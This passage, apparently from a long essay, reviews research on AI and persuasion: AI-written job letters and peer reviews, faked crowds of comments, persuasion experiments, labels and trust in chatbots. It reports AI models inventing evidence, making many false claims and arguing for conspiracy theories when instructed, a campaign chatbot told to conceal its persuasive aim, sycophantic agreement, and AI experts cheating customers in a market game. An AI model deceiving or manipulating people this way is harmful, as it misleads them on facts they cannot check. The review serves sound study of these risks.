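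Suppose an employer gives applicants who send a carefully tailored letter a better chance of a job, and that this is worth 3 units to each applicant. Writing the letter takes 1 unit of effort for a diligent applicant and 4 for a careless one. The diligent applicant gains 2 by writing and the careless one would lose 1, so only the diligent write, and the employer can tell the two apart by who sends a letter. If AI cuts the effort to 0.1 for both, each gains 2.9 and both send a letter. The letter then has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning both types are equally likely to send one, and a sensible employer stops rewarding it.

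For the signal to work, the reward has to lie between the two costs. A letter that cost everybody 2 units would give the employer no information. The cost to honest senders can also be small. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) makes this point about animals and applies it to photographs, arguing that they stay reliable partly because a convincing fake takes more skill and time than a genuine snapshot. Veo 3 and Sora 2 have weakened that argument. The paper's other safeguards, such as punishment for cheats, still work to some extent against people whom others can identify.

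Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the loss on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well proposals for coding jobs were tailored to each job. Before such models became widespread, a markedly better-tailored proposal (one standard deviation higher on this score) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring helped employers choose well because it reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job.

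After AI models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less effort scored higher.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without any written signal. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers have little besides price to judge by. This resembles a mild case of Akerlof's market for lemons. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only about 1%. Because the model removes the signal completely, these figures are better read as an estimate of what writing was worth than as a record of what has happened since.

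Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what actually happened on the same website after it introduced the tool in April 2023, using more than 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so workers who still wrote their own lost most of the benefit of doing so.

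Employers turned instead to the website's reputation scores, and the link between those scores and replies strengthened by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, but workers without a record may find it harder to get started. Reputation may also be a poor replacement, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker, apart from the proposal and the price, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

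Workers submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing, but those who spent longer revising got more offers, so effort still has value. However, a reader sees only the finished letter, not how long the worker spent on it.

### What happened to peer review

Researchers who review papers for scientific journals and conferences are short of time, so they also look for signs of effort. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), complex writing used to go with a better reception from reviewers, but among papers written with AI help it went with a worse one. The paper warns that if prose stops being a useful guide, editors may pay more attention to an author's fame and university. This would be the same reliance on reputation as on Freelancer.com, and it would disadvantage the unknown authors whom AI could otherwise help to write well.

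*More Versus Better* (2026), a report on the management journal *Organization Science*, observes that authors still lose time while each submission is under review. Their decision to submit a paper is therefore still some evidence of what they think of it, even if the writing took little effort.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that AI-written reviews also became more common between 2022 and 2025 in samples from the AI conference ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. These reviews seem to have affected decisions at ICLR. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated in *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 conference involved AI, and that papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had received such a review.

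Nobody knows exactly what share of peer reviews are now written with AI, because detectors give different results. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as AI-polished and 44% as human, while the paper's own detector, also called Sem-Detect, classed 5% as AI-generated, 61% as AI-polished and 34% as human. The two differ on how many reviews AI generated rather than polished, but both put more than half in one of those two categories.

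### Can readers tell?

Most people cannot reliably recognise AI text by reading it. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked 4,600 people to judge short self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and home-rental websites. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They tended to take contractions, first-person words and mentions of family as signs of a human author, and the researchers showed that a model using these cues could produce profiles that people judged more human than the real ones.

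That study used models that are now several generations old, but people's average accuracy has not improved much since. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people detected them with an average accuracy of 52% for text, 57% for video and 62% for audio. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes in its review of the research on video that people also tend to overestimate their skill.

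Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave 300 articles to five people who regularly used AI for writing. The majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI text had been through software meant to disguise it. The readers noticed stock vocabulary, tidy structure and a lack of originality. But five experienced readers pooling their verdicts on whole articles are very different from a voter glancing at a leaflet, and newer models may produce text without these signs.

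Detection software gives a rough idea of how much AI text people could be reading. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran a detector over 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of the new ones by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. Readers probably saw a smaller share, since only 14% of the articles Graphite found in Google's search results were AI-written. The share was also lower in newspapers. Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles published by American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and estimated that about 9% were partly or wholly AI-written. They examined 100 of these by hand and found a disclosure of AI use in only five.

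If the resident learned that a machine wrote a leaflet, they would have less reason to trust its accident figures, because the polished writing would not be evidence of care. They would still not know whether the figures are right.

### Crowds with one operator

Five hundred individually worded letters to a council used to be decent evidence that several hundred residents cared about the subject. At twenty minutes each, one person would have needed about 167 hours to write them all, and the differences between them suggested independent sources. A language model can now produce such letters in a few minutes, each with its own grievance, spelling mistakes and family history. One campaigner can therefore imitate independent agreement, even though the letters provide no more evidence of public concern than a single letter would.

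Campaigns to fake public support predate generative AI. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Repeated phrases helped expose many of them. AI makes it easy to avoid this clue by wording each comment differently.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, describes such accounts as fake people and notes that they can vouch for other fakes. They may share a fabricated video and post approving comments that make it look genuine. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. During the Israeli air strikes of June 2025, the network posted what was probably an AI-made video of an explosion at a Tehran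 prison, and some news organisations shared it.

Fake comments can also serve as material for a news story. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a network that probably came from China. The network had generated dozens of comments attacking a Taiwanese video game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article saying that the game faced a widespread backlash. Someone who checked the article against the comments would have found that they matched.

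Some operations are far larger. In February 2026 OpenAI described another user, with links to Chinese law enforcement, whose notes referred to hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. These figures measure effort, not how many people the accounts persuaded.

Ordinary lobbying has produced similar cases. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 on a campaign against a plan by Southern California's air-quality regulator to phase out gas heaters. The regulator had received more than 20,000 comments through a company that advertised an AI-powered platform. When its staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not sent anything. The regulator's board rejected the plan in June 2025, though nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote.

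False crowds also give officials a liar's dividend. If 500 real residents write to object to the speed limit, a council that doesn't want to listen can now say that a machine probably wrote the letters.

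## Experiments on AI persuasion, 2023 to 2026: do arguments work without a trusted speaker, and do true ones work better?

A council that suspects a machine wrote the letters it receives could ignore who sent them and judge only the arguments. Since 2023, researchers have put many thousands of people in roughly that position by having them read or discuss arguments from a speaker with no name, record or reputation. These experiments test whether arguments can persuade people who have no particular reason to trust the speaker, and whether true arguments persuade better.

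### How a persuasion experiment measures its effect

Suppose researchers want to measure how well a chatbot argues for the lower speed limit. They ask participants to rate their agreement with the limit from 0 to 100. Then they randomly assign half to discuss the limit with the chatbot and the other half, the control group, to chat with it about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone gives a second rating. If both groups start at 45 on average, and the first group finishes at 56 and the control group at 46, the persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because people sometimes give a different answer the second time for no particular reason.

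An average effect of 10 points can combine large shifts in some people with almost none in others. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. About half of them barely moved, while the others moved a long way early on and then partly back. A 10-point effect also doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the speed limit.

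### From single messages to conversations

The first experiments used short written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 4,829 people and models from the GPT-3 family. The messages shifted opinions even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was just as low two months later. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy believers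 were largely immune to evidence, so the result was encouraging for anyone who hopes that arguments can work on their own.

At that stage, AI did not seem to argue better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). The studies' results varied considerably, and several used models that were already old. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

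### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

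Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Training a model to persuade could add more. In one method, a second model predicted how each of at least a dozen possible replies would affect the listener, and the chatbot sent the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. A campaign therefore doesn't need the best model to persuade people.

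The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just told to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That figure is a correlation, and it is imprecise because there were only eight instructions to compare, but better-trained models also persuaded more when they made more claims.

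The extra claims were less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. Its listeners therefore heard roughly twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

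Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the falsehoods were a by-product of making so many claims and did not themselves persuade anyone. When they told one model to make up evidence, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying works.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). According to Science in Poland, in the 2024 US presidential election a model that discussed policy on behalf of Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects were about four times as large as those of campaign advertising in the two previous presidential elections. 404 Media's *Scientists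 Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports shifts of up to 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Rand, who also worked on this study, told AFP that about one in ten of the Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that facts and policy again worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they had reason to discount what it said, but many shifted their views anyway. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful (Nature Asia). A voter who heard both sides would therefore have heard more false claims from the right-wing side, even if no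 campaign had decided to lie.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with more skilled persuaders than crowd workers. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best tenth or so. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was a mixture of leading models from several companies. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

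| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the ordinary, tournament or debating groups was reliably better than the AI.

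The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and did not ask them to guess. So the AI won without a label that might have helped or hurt it. Some participants must have suspected they were talking to an AI, though, because its replies averaged 294 words and started arriving in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

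That difference seems to account for the AI's lead. In a further condition, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Chatbots are evidently good at producing a lot of relevant material quickly, but there is little sign here that they have a special way of influencing people.

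The comparison slightly disadvantaged the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A doctor or an old friend might have done better, because the listener would have had reasons to trust the speaker.

The last experiment measured donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity over seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The bonus was small and came from the research budget, but a donation is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale.

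When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, most of the effects had gone. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. A single conversation can therefore matter a good deal the week before a vote, but much less a year before.

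### Can listeners tell when the argument is false?

Defenders of the marketplace of ideas would welcome all of this if true arguments persuaded better than false ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Most of them had a chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

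People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one they got 55%. The figures for human partners were 78% and 62%. Since partners were equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, a quiz taker could expect to get about 69% right after ten rounds of discussion with Claude and 70% with a human partner, which is no better than working alone.

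True arguments may still have had an advantage. When people answered alone, 30 of every 100 answers were wrong. An honest Claude corrected a net 12 of those 30, or about 40%, while a dishonest Claude turned a net 15 of the 70 correct answers into wrong ones, or about 20%. So it was easier to talk people out of a mistake than out of a correct answer. This could be because true arguments are more persuasive, or just because many of the people who were right already knew the answer. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar pattern.

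Quiz takers also learned from experience. Over the ten questions, they became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, but there was no clear decline when it argued for right ones. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued for the other, they followed its advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% before. This is a small-scale example of judging a speaker by track record, as Goldman describes. The learning depended on people knowing a few of the answers themselves, and Liu and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis.

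Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. In most of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows how far average belief moved and how many of the claims in favour of the theories were false.

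| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When models were free to lie, neither the case for a conspiracy theory nor the case against it had a consistent advantage. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version was just as willing to argue for the theories. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against one. Costello and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed hearing something new, and that a chatbot seems friendlier when it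 agrees with a half-formed suspicion than when it challenges it.

There were some signs that true arguments had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So false arguments made many people somewhat more suspicious, while true ones led a smaller number to give up the theory almost entirely.

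A larger difference appeared when participants wrote a social media post about their theory and stated how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would have posted in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by less than 9 points even with the most effective models, and the rise was not statistically clear. This second group found the theory more believable than before but was still reluctant to support it publicly. They seem to have been more careful about what they shared than about what they believed, perhaps because sharing a false post can damage a person's reputation.

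The simplest remedy, telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by nearly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it once it started listing real facts. By a rough calculation, those conversations explain about half of the drop. The rest came from weaker arguments, because even when the model did argue for the theory, it persuaded people only about 64% as much as it had without the instruction.

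GPT-5.2 behaved in a similar way without the instruction. Like the others, it was allowed to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of request. The other three companies' models complied in about nine out of ten conversations.

People came to believe the theories slightly more even when the model was told to say only true things. Most of its claims were accurate, so a line-by-line fact-check would have found little to correct. But the model could still choose which facts to mention and leave out the context, like the advocate in the coin-flip example.

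The researchers then told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. After this correction, belief in the first experiment fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The harm was therefore reversible, at least in the short run. But outside a laboratory, few people who hear a falsehood get a point-by-point reply within minutes from someone who knows exactly what they heard. It is also hard to tell how much of the drop came from the rebuttals and how much from learning that the first speaker had been lying.

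### Good reasons, or too many claims to check?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments could be evidence of either. People may change their minds because they follow the argument and find it good, or they may give way because they face dozens of claims they cannot check.

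*Just the Facts* (2026), which tested what made the anti-conspiracy conversations persuasive, gives the clearest support for the idea that people follow reasons. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, it did much worse. If chatbots worked by flattery or psychological tricks, removing the evidence should not have hurt their performance so much. Nothing else the researchers changed made a detectable difference. The AI did about as well when it supplied relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone, and warning people that it would try to persuade them did not clearly weaken its effect. Hackenburg's finding that facts persuade better than storytelling and moral appeals supports the same conclusion.

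*Just the Facts* also seems to count against the idea that people are overwhelmed, because the AI was about as persuasive with half as many words and a third fewer claims. This is compatible with the debaters experiment, even though shorter and slower replies there, with 12 claims instead of 37, made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. Persuasion in that experiment rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving should reduce it by about the same amount, and a cut of one-third should reduce it by about 1.5 points. The comparisons in *Just the Facts* had margins of error of around 4 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a loss of that size.

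Other findings fit less well with the idea that listeners weigh reasons carefully. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

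The most plausible interpretation is that people respond to reasons but, like the resident with the leaflet, cannot tell whether the premises are true. This would explain why evidence matters so much, why invented evidence works nearly as well as real evidence, and why people did better in the quiz once they could compare some of Claude's claims with what they already knew.

If that is right, someone who talks to one of these chatbots is taking its word for about 37 factual claims. Because all 37 come from one source, they may all be worthless if that source is unreliable. The experiments suggest that people don't discount the claims nearly enough for this risk.

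The mistake may come from a sensible habit of treating a large supply of facts as a sign of expertise. Until recently it was a fairly good sign, because someone who could produce a dozen relevant facts in a short conversation had usually studied the subject. It was a costly signal in Spence's sense, like the tailored job application, and it has lost its value for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but their data cannot separate this from simpler explanations. For example, a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing.

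The speaker's standing still made some difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when those people thought it was politically biased. Moore and colleagues found that messages appealing to authority were associated with less persuasion. They had only 32 conversations of their own, but older data showed the same pattern. So people did not need to trust the speaker to be persuaded, but a specific reason for distrust could weaken an argument's effect.

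None of these studies let two persuaders argue in front of the same listener, which is what a marketplace of ideas is supposed to provide. The conspiracy experiments allow a rough guess at what would happen. Assuming the effects of the two sides add up, a listener who heard the standard GPT-4o argue for a theory and then against it would end up about where they started if both sides could invent evidence, and about 6 points less inclined to believe the theory if both had to be truthful. Real effects may not add up this way, and a rival who can answer specific claims might do better, as the corrections did. But the gain from truthful competition depends on the dishonest side following the rule to be truthful, and in these experiments the researchers wrote the instructions for both sides.

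## Who gets believed when a machine speaks? Labels, trust in chatbots and influence outside the laboratory

The people in these experiments had agreed to pay attention to the messages. A resident who receives an AI-written leaflet supporting a lower speed limit may throw it away unread, or may read it, distrust it and still come to favour the lower limit slightly more. Attention, credibility and persuasion are separate outcomes, and studies of AI persuasion often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

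### The same text under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a label by changing only a message's stated author. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label and about 1 point compared with the human expert label, neither distinguishable from zero. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

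Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but support for the policy hardly changed. The drop in rated accuracy was about two-thirds smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so some of it probably came from unfamiliarity with the technology.

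Wang and colleagues gave every participant an article to read, so they had no comparison group to show how much the article itself persuaded people. If one short article changes few minds about basic income, a label can't reduce its effect by much. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support before and after participants read a message. However, they chose policies on which few people had firm views, and their labels described both the AI and the human author as experts.

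Earlier studies disagree more than these two. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match its measured effect. In one of their experiments, a chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI.

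### How a label can lower credibility and leave persuasion intact

Part of the explanation may be that the drop in rated accuracy was small, about 4% of the scale in the British study. If a message that normally moves people 10 points lost 4% of its effect, it would still move them 9.6 points, and the American experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 2 points. So a label might weaken persuasion slightly without either study detecting it.

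The author's identity may also be less useful to readers once they have an argument to consider. They still depend on the author for the facts, but they can't learn from the label "AI-generated" how often that particular AI gets facts wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) observes that a source label categorizes a text without providing evidence about the text itself.

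People use such categories when they have little else to judge by. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers trusted comments with faulty reasoning more when the comments were labelled as human than when they were labelled as AI with human help. Frequent use of AI did not seem to protect readers from this bias.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled material. The EEG paper's review of earlier research describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some disputed items make the others seem more credible, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. It also describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If AI labels on leaflets work in the same way, a campaign that dishonestly omits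 its label will seem more credible because other campaigns include theirs.

### Saying what the chatbot is for

A label that identifies a chatbot as an AI does not disclose its purpose, which may matter more. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's goal and part of its instructions, including an order not to admit that it was trying to persuade them.

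The chatbot moved the unlabelled group by 12.6 points, the group with the AI notice by 13.1, and the group that had read its instructions by only 6.3. The plain notice probably failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more in their heads and thought worse of the campaign behind it, but they did not end the conversation early.

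This roughly follows Bayes's rule. The chatbot's endorsement, like the paid campaigner's, carries no information, although its facts still might. But in *Just the Facts*, warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not clearly weaken its effect. The results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure mentioned the order to conceal the goal, which made the chatbot look dishonest as well as partisan. They tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they cannot say which part worked. They also note that disclosure depends on the campaign to report the chatbot's purpose truthfully.

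Warnings may do less when the chatbot takes the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and think it less objective. But it did not clearly make them less convinced that they had been in the right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

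The paper's title overstates the contrast. The warning banner lowered ratings of objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are close enough that the banner may have had a similar, small effect on both.

### Trust without a track record

People might learn more about an AI assistant's reliability from using it than from a label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer either every time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer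 after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Answers revealed? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

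People who saw the answers trusted the unreliable adviser much less, while those who did not see them trusted both about equally (the gap in the last row could be chance). Most of these participants were psychology students answering puzzles, but the conditions without answers resemble politics, where voters aren't told after the vote which speed limit was correct.

Even people who had watched the adviser fail four times followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure. They knew it was often wrong and rated it accordingly in a survey afterwards, but they could not tell whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. The distinction is useful because a reader who thinks a newspaper is careless will discount its reports in general, while one who thinks it is lying for a party will look for ways its reports favour that party.

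Trust in the adviser started high and fell after bad experiences. In a further experiment with paid online participants, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. The gap appeared in the first conversation, before either had a track record. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but it could equally come from better arguments. The researchers called both kinds "an advisor", and the AI's messages were about four times as long.

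Another result suggests that much of the AI's influence came from its arguments, even though they were for a wrong answer. Among people who were confident of a correct answer, 17% switched after seeing only a line saying that an AI assistant favoured the other one, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the AI.

True arguments had an advantage only when listeners already knew something. The researchers estimate that an AI arguing against someone who was 50% confident did about equally well with a true answer and a false one. Against someone who was 90% confident, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. A marketplace of ideas therefore seems to work less well when the audience knows little and needs it more.

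### Do people think machines are less biased?

Listeners might think a machine fairer than a human speaker because it has no salary or party to protect. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that people may find some arguments more credible from an AI than from a person they would ignore. There is little direct evidence for this. If a reputation for fairness gave chatbots a large advantage, the immigration chatbot should have done better when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, and the AI label in the American experiment should have done better than the human expert label. Neither happened. Such a reputation might still help with listeners who strongly distrust the other party, but an average over all listeners would hide that effect.

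People can also be warier of machines than of humans when they have money at stake. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up a market in which customers with a problem of unknown size could pay an expert to fix it. The expert could cheat by selling a cheap treatment that might not work. When experts were not liable for failure, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. Their caution was sensible, because the human experts were often more honest than their financial interests required, while the AI experts earned more at their customers' expense.

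In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. When customers could see that objective, they chose in large numbers the experts who had set their AI to serve customers' interests as well as profits. Disclosure raised trust here but lowered it in the British chatbot experiment. In both cases people responded to the machine's objective, which was much more informative than knowing only that it was a machine.

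### The covert experiment on Reddit

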